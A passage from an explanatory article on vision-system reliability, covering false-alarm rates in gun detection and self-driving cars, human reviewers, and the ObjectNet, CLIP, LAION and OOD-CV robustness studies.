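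What counts as a check also matters. A camera that examines one frame per second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one frame in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, the camera produces between eight and nine false alarms a day, although many of them might come from the same object.

A higher confidence threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed guns, and a school may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. How many it can accept depends on what follows an alarm, since a second look at a picture is far less serious than sending police to confront a student.

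### Several frames and extra sensors

Requiring the system to detect a gun in two frames in a row reduces false alarms, but the second frame shows the same bag in the same hand under the same light, so the same error can recur. If half of the false alarms recur in the second frame, the false-alarm rate falls only from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, and about 2 percent of alarms are real. If errors in the two frames were independent, the rate would fall to one in 100 million, and nearly every alarm would be real.

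Extra video frames help more when the view changes between them. A bag that looks like a gun from one side may look like a bag once the person turns. But a car keeps moving while it collects more frames, and the Tempe car collected data for more than five seconds without producing a stable label. Its designers could have programmed it to treat the changing labels as a warning.

A second kind of sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 10 percent of obstacles in fog, independently of each other, and each reports a nonexistent obstacle in 1 percent of checks. The result depends on how the car combines them:

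| Rule | Obstacles missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 2% |
| Brake only if both do | 19% | 0.01% |

Neither rule reduces both errors. In a car, false reports are also dangerous, because braking hard for nothing can cause a collision from behind. The sensors' independence is also an assumption. Glare that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, so a car with both has an advantage in low sun. But the sensors in Tempe all fed the same software, which predicted the wrong path from their combined data, and more sensors can't correct that kind of mistake.

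Radar can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, which is often enough for a car. But a school needs to know whether the object is a gun, and a second camera of the same kind, running the same network, may well repeat the first one's error.

### People as the last check

A person who looks at each picture before anyone calls the police can remove most false alarms. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95 percent of the false alarms and passes on 95 percent of the real ones. Of the 100 false alarms in the first example, five remain. About one in six of the alarms passed on is now real, up from one in 100, but most of the alarms that reach the police are still false.

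Human reviewers can't correct every error. Someone who sees only the alarms can't catch a gun that the system missed. If the picture is too dark or blurred to show what the object is, the reviewer has no more information than the network had, and may pass the alarm on to be safe. If 99 of every 100 alarms are false, the reviewer may also start to dismiss them out of habit. Even correctly cancelling an alarm doesn't help if someone has already acted on it and never learns of the cancellation.

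Drivers who supervise a car have a harder task than reviewers, because nothing alerts them when they need to look. Digital Trends describes the usual result as automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant the more smoothly a system works. In Tempe, the operator was watching a video and noticed Herzberg too late. According to Fortune, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars to one operator a few months earlier.

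NHTSA suspects a similar problem in its investigation of FSD. The drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the car had entered conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its July letter, the agency asks Tesla whether some of its public statements gave a false impression, including chief executive Elon Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions". CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Tesla says drivers must be fully attentive.

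An attentive driver still needs time to react. At 74 miles per hour, the speed of the car in Williston, a driver who takes a second and a half to respond to a warning travels about 50 metres before braking. In glare or fog, the driver may also see the obstacle late, so the car has to warn the driver as soon as visibility worsens, before any obstacle appears.

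## Whether broader training data removes the failures

If networks fail on unusual views because such views are rare in their training pictures, a broader training set should help, and sometimes it seems to. Gemini 1.5 named turned objects almost as well as people did, and networks trained on the full ImageNet database mistook fewer bird feeders for hummingbirds. But vision-language models still did badly in dark rooms. The ObjectNet test allows comparison over several years because its pictures have stayed the same while training sets have grown from about a million pictures to hundreds of millions and more.

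### Photographs taken to instructions

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to photograph objects in their own homes. Each worker picked an available object from a short list, and a phone app randomly assigned one of four kinds of room, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. An animated box with labelled faces showed the rotation, then stayed on the screen as a guide. Workers usually matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

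Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures. The researchers threw out about half, often because a worker had photographed an image of the object on a screen. The remaining 50,000 pictures show 313 classes of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Most objects are near the centre and in full view, which makes the pictures easier than many in ImageNet.

ObjectNet is for testing only. It has no training pictures, and its licence forbids using the test pictures to adjust a model. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can recognise copies in other datasets.

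Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers, released between 2012 and 2018 and all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet pictures than on ImageNet pictures. ResNet-152 got 29 percent of the ObjectNet pictures right. The newer classifiers did better on both datasets, but the gap did not close. In a preliminary trial, seven people scored about 95 percent on ObjectNet, but they had to say which objects were in the scene, which is easier than naming the one object that the label refers to.

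The paper attributes much of the drop to the three things the app controlled. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 15 between viewpoints and 20 between rotations. The true differences are probably smaller, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so luck alone would produce a gap of roughly 10 points or more between the best and worst rooms. The total drop is much too large to be luck, but it is uncertain how much of it comes from room, viewpoint or rotation.

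### Cropping the pictures to the object

A photograph of a teapot in a kitchen usually shows other objects too, and a classifier that names one of them is marked wrong. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, therefore drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 pictures of the shared classes and gave the classifiers only the contents of the box.

Accuracy on the boxes around objects was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues published for whole pictures, which shrank ObjectNet's accuracy drop relative to ImageNet from 40–45 points to 25–35. When Borji ran his own program on both the whole pictures and the boxes, the gain was 20 to 30 points. The second comparison is fairer because he prepared both sets of pictures in the same way. But his scores on whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because he didn't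 use altered copies of each picture at test time. Even a gain of 25 points over the best published score would leave ObjectNet harder than ImageNet.

Bananas improved most strikingly of the classes he describes, from 27 percent on whole pictures to 70 percent on pictures cropped to the object's box. Part of the gain may come from magnifying the object, as with the camera-trap animals.

Borji also looked through the pictures informally and judged that many are hard even for people, so some of the remaining gap may come from pictures that nobody could name reliably. The 95 percent score comes from a preliminary trial, and neither it nor the informal inspection is a firm measure of how well people do.

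### ObjectNet scores since 2019

The next table shows ObjectNet scores up to 2025. The CLIP scores come from *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), and the 2025 scores come from Janouskova and colleagues' work on separating objects from backgrounds.

| Model | Training pictures | Year of test | Method | Accuracy (%) |
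|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2019 | Whole picture | 29 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million with captions | 2023 | Matching to class names | 44.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenCLIP | 413 million with captions | 2023 | Matching to class names | 43.9 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 2025 | Whole picture | 25.7 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 2025 | Middle of the picture | 37.5 |
| SigLIP2 | Captioned pictures | 2025 | Whole picture | 60.7 |
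| SigLIP2 | Captioned pictures | 2025 | Whole picture and object combined | 64.0 |

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. ConvNeXt is much newer than ResNet-152 but scored lower on whole pictures. ConvNeXt's two scores show that the way a program prepares the pictures can affect a score as much as several years of progress.

The comparison within the 2025 test is more reliable. ConvNeXt and SigLIP2 were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP2 was 35 points better on ObjectNet, and still 23 points better when ConvNeXt had the benefit of cropping. The two networks also differ in design and training method, so the training images may not explain the whole gap. SigLIP2's 64 percent is still well below the 95 percent reported for people, though larger vision-language models may do better.

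### Accuracy on the line

SigLIP2's result is unusual because accuracy on shifted pictures normally goes together with accuracy on ordinary ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and tested them on ordinary and shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually lay close to a straight line:

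Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 1 for 84.1 percent and 2 for 97.7 percent. This stretches the scale near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. The numbers a and b depend on the shift but are the same for all the models.

For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on ImageNetV2, the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in shifted accuracy. For camera traps at new sites, it accounted for 88 percent among networks first trained on ImageNet and 54 percent among those trained only on camera-trap pictures. For some shifts there was no useful line. Networks that were 95 percent accurate on ordinary slides of breast tissue scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from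 a new hospital.

Where the line held, training longer or on more pictures of the same kind moved a model along it, not above it. Researchers use the term effective robustness for the distance above the line, which is the model's actual accuracy on shifted pictures minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary accuracy. Suppose that a is 1 and b is −1:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Predicted on shifted pictures (%) | Actual on shifted pictures (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
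|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| B | 97.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 |
| C | 84.1 | 50.0 | 62.0 | 12 |

B performs best on shifted pictures, but its effective robustness is zero because its higher accuracy on ordinary pictures fully accounts for the gain. C is no better than A on ordinary pictures but performs better than A on shifted ones.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why the line appears. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on how far the clouds lie from the boundary relative to their spread. If a shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, the ratio changes by the same factor for every such classifier:

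Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction, but this has little effect because in so many dimensions a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary. The exception is a classifier whose extra training data contain information about the shift's direction. It can place its boundary accordingly and end up above the line.

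Training first on ImageNet changed the relation between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy on shifted ones for camera traps, but not for satellite pictures. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with cameras at new sites but is of little use for satellites, which always look straight down. If they are right, a broader training set helps when it varies in the same way as the pictures the model will be used on.

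Models that score higher on an original test often score higher on new images too, and plotting the two scores gives roughly a straight line. In one study, CLIP departed only slightly from this line on a remake of CIFAR-10, a test of tiny pictures. It departed much further on sketches, and researchers disagree about why.

### Removing the closest pictures

One explanation for CLIP's robustness is that a network trained on hundreds of millions of varied pictures learns features that it couldn't learn from a narrow set. The other is that the web already contains pictures like those in the tests, so the tests no longer measure how CLIP handles unfamiliar kinds of pictures. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures used to train CLIP models, contains near copies of 3.1 percent of the drawings in a test called ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04 percent for ImageNet's training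 set.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model correctly identified 35 percent of sketches with no close match in its training set and up to 69 percent of sketches that had a copy there. This doesn't prove that the copies helped, because common objects may be both easier to identify and more likely to have copies. The researchers therefore removed pictures from the training set and retrained the model.

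They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION plus the ImageNet training set. A separate CLIP model measured the similarity s between pictures. For each test picture t, they deleted every LAION picture x for which

s(t, x) > the highest similarity between t and any ImageNet training picture

After this, no remaining picture was closer to a test picture than the closest ImageNet picture was. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of new CLIP models.

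| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| Those close to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 50.1 | 43.7 |
| Those close to any of six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1 | 44.4 |

Removing the sketches closest to the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on sketches by only about 5 points, to 44.8 percent. The retrained model scored 68.3 percent on ImageNet. The trend for networks trained on ImageNet alone predicts about 14 percent on sketches for a model with that score, so the model's effective robustness, its margin over this prediction, was still about 31 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

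Removing near copies from LAION made practically no difference to CLIP's score on ObjectNet. There were few to remove, because LAION was not noticeably closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was. Near copies therefore can't explain the score. However, the similarity measure mainly reflects a picture's content and style. It may rate a chair seen from the front as close to a chair seen from behind, so it is poor at finding photographs with the same unusual pose.

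### A training set without drawings

A year later, much of the same team challenged its own conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). Removing the closest sketches had left millions of other drawings in the training set. At least 6.4 percent of the remaining pictures were drawings, paintings or similar images. A network trained on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs may recognize sketches of dogs more easily, even if none of the training sketches match them.

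The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train a program that separates photographs from drawings. They set the program to discard doubtful cases, which left about 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP models on these photographs and on mixed sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy in percent on tests from which they removed pictures of the wrong kind. The photograph tests include ObjectNet.

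| Training set | Photographs | Drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by drawings | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without drawings were less than half as accurate on drawings as models trained with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs did not make up for the missing drawings. For drawings, this is strong evidence for the second explanation, and it corrects the 2023 paper's interpretation of its results.

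On the photograph tests, however, the model trained only on photographs did as well as the other models. Its effective robustness on ObjectNet and two other photograph tests, taken together, matched that of models trained on unfiltered LAION pictures. Drawings therefore don't explain CLIP's advantage on ObjectNet. But the 57 million photographs probably include many household objects lying on their sides or in the wrong room. Testing whether CLIP learned from these or from variety in general would require removing all such photographs and training again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for other shifts but acknowledge that some would be hard to define well enough to sort the pictures.

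A household robot that encounters an overturned chair benefits from broader training data under either explanation. The dispute matters for conditions that are rare on the web, because under the second explanation a model can't be trusted in them, however large its training set. The 2024 experiments also suggest which images to collect. A modest number of drawings raised accuracy on drawings more than a much larger number of extra photographs did, and models that had started with more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. If other shifts work the same way, pictures taken in dark rooms would improve recognition in dark rooms more than a much larger number of extra daylight photographs.

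Adding pictures of the right kind may still not be enough. Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and trained ResNet-152 further on pictures from the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 29 to 39 percent with eight pictures per class, 45 percent with 16 and 50 percent with 64. They retrained only the last layer, so the network could only reweigh features it had already learned from ImageNet. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

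The most recent evidence comes from distorted pictures. *LAION-C* argues that blur and compression are so common on the web that ImageNet-C, the older test of digital alterations, is no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web pictures. It introduces six new distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to those models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on them, which favours the first explanation, since the models had presumably seen little like them. But the distortions alter a flat picture and don't rotate the object, change the lighting in the scene or place the object in a misleading setting, so success on them may not carry over to those changes.

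### Changing one thing at a time

ObjectNet changes the room, the viewpoint and the rotation together. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate such changes for ten classes of vehicles and furniture. They searched the web with odd combinations such as "car+hotdog" and kept pictures that were unusual in only one respect. For pose and shape, they also divided an existing collection so that the training and test pictures didn't overlap. Three people then removed training pictures that looked too much like the test pictures.

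*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the test to 13,762 unusual pictures and added objects partly hidden behind pasted animals, plants and people. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier with and without PixMix, a method that digitally alters the training pictures. It also gives the average precision of a Faster-RCNN detector.

| What is unusual | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with PixMix | Faster-RCNN |
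|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.9 | 85.3 | 40.6 |
| Pose | 76.1 | 76.0 | 30.4 |
| Weather | 71.5 | 75.6 | 28.3 |
| Shape | 68.7 | 69.0 | 34.9 |
| Texture | 67.6 | 67.9 | 34.6 |
| Context | 65.1 | 66.9 | 27.0 |
| Object partly hidden | 58.5 | 59.8 | 10.0 |

Unusual poses caused the classifier's smallest loss, 8 points. The much larger losses on overturned virtual buses are consistent with this, because the OOD-CV pictures are real photographs of poses that someone came across and chose to photograph. Few of these poses are as extreme as a random rotation.

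Which changes are hardest depends heavily on the pictures. In the first version of the test, weather lowered ResNet-50's score the most, by 16.0 points, while context lowered it by only 6.5. In the second version, the drops were 12.4 points for weather and 18.8 for context. Both versions cropped the pictures to a box around the object, which removed most of the background. Hidden objects and unusual contexts are clearly hard for these networks, but the results don't support a general ranking.

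Combined changes reduced accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. The classifier's ordinary accuracy was 83.9 percent, and it kept 91 percent of that with unusual poses and 78 percent with unusual contexts. If the two losses were independent, accuracy with both would be 0.91 × 0.78 × 83.9, or about 60 percent, but it was 43.5 percent. The combined test used different pictures, which may be harder for other reasons, but accuracy was also lower than independence would predict when pose and shape were combined with each of the other changes. A network trained on odd poses and odd places separately may therefore still do poorly when they occur together.

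PixMix improved results by 4 points in bad weather but didn't help with unusual poses. Altering a photo's pixels can imitate fog but can't show another side of the object, so more varied poses have to come from new photographs or 3D models.

All these networks were trained on ImageNet and then on 8,532 pictures of the ten classes. The experiments therefore measure how hard each change is after fairly narrow training, and different changes might be hard for a model trained on billions of pictures.

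### Whether the type of network matters

Zhao and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size. Swin-T was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures but lost about as much accuracy under each change. MobileNetV3, a smaller network meant for phones, scored 4 to 7 points lower than ResNet-50 on both ordinary and changed pictures. Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern: when accuracy on changed pictures is plotted against accuracy on ordinary ones, very different kinds of model often fall on the same line.

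A built-in model of an object's 3D geometry did make a difference in another task, estimating the object's orientation. The next table gives the percentage of estimates within 30 degrees of the correct orientation for NeMo, which has such a model, and for a ResNet-50 network without one.

| What is unusual | ResNet-50 | NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Pose | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| Shape | 43.5 | 51.7 |
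| Texture | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Weather | 49.5 | 49.8 |

NeMo led by 4 points on ordinary pictures, 12 on unusual poses and 8 on unusual shapes, but had almost no lead on texture and weather. Training it with AugMix raised its results in bad weather from 49.8 to 56.7 percent. NeMo and AugMix address different weaknesses, so engineers can use them together.

The researchers trained a separate pose estimator for each class, so we can't tell from NeMo's results whether it would name objects better. In a further test, networks had to estimate both class and pose, and one with a 3D object model did considerably better than ResNet-50. That score combines the two tasks, so some of the advantage may again come from better pose estimates rather than better naming.
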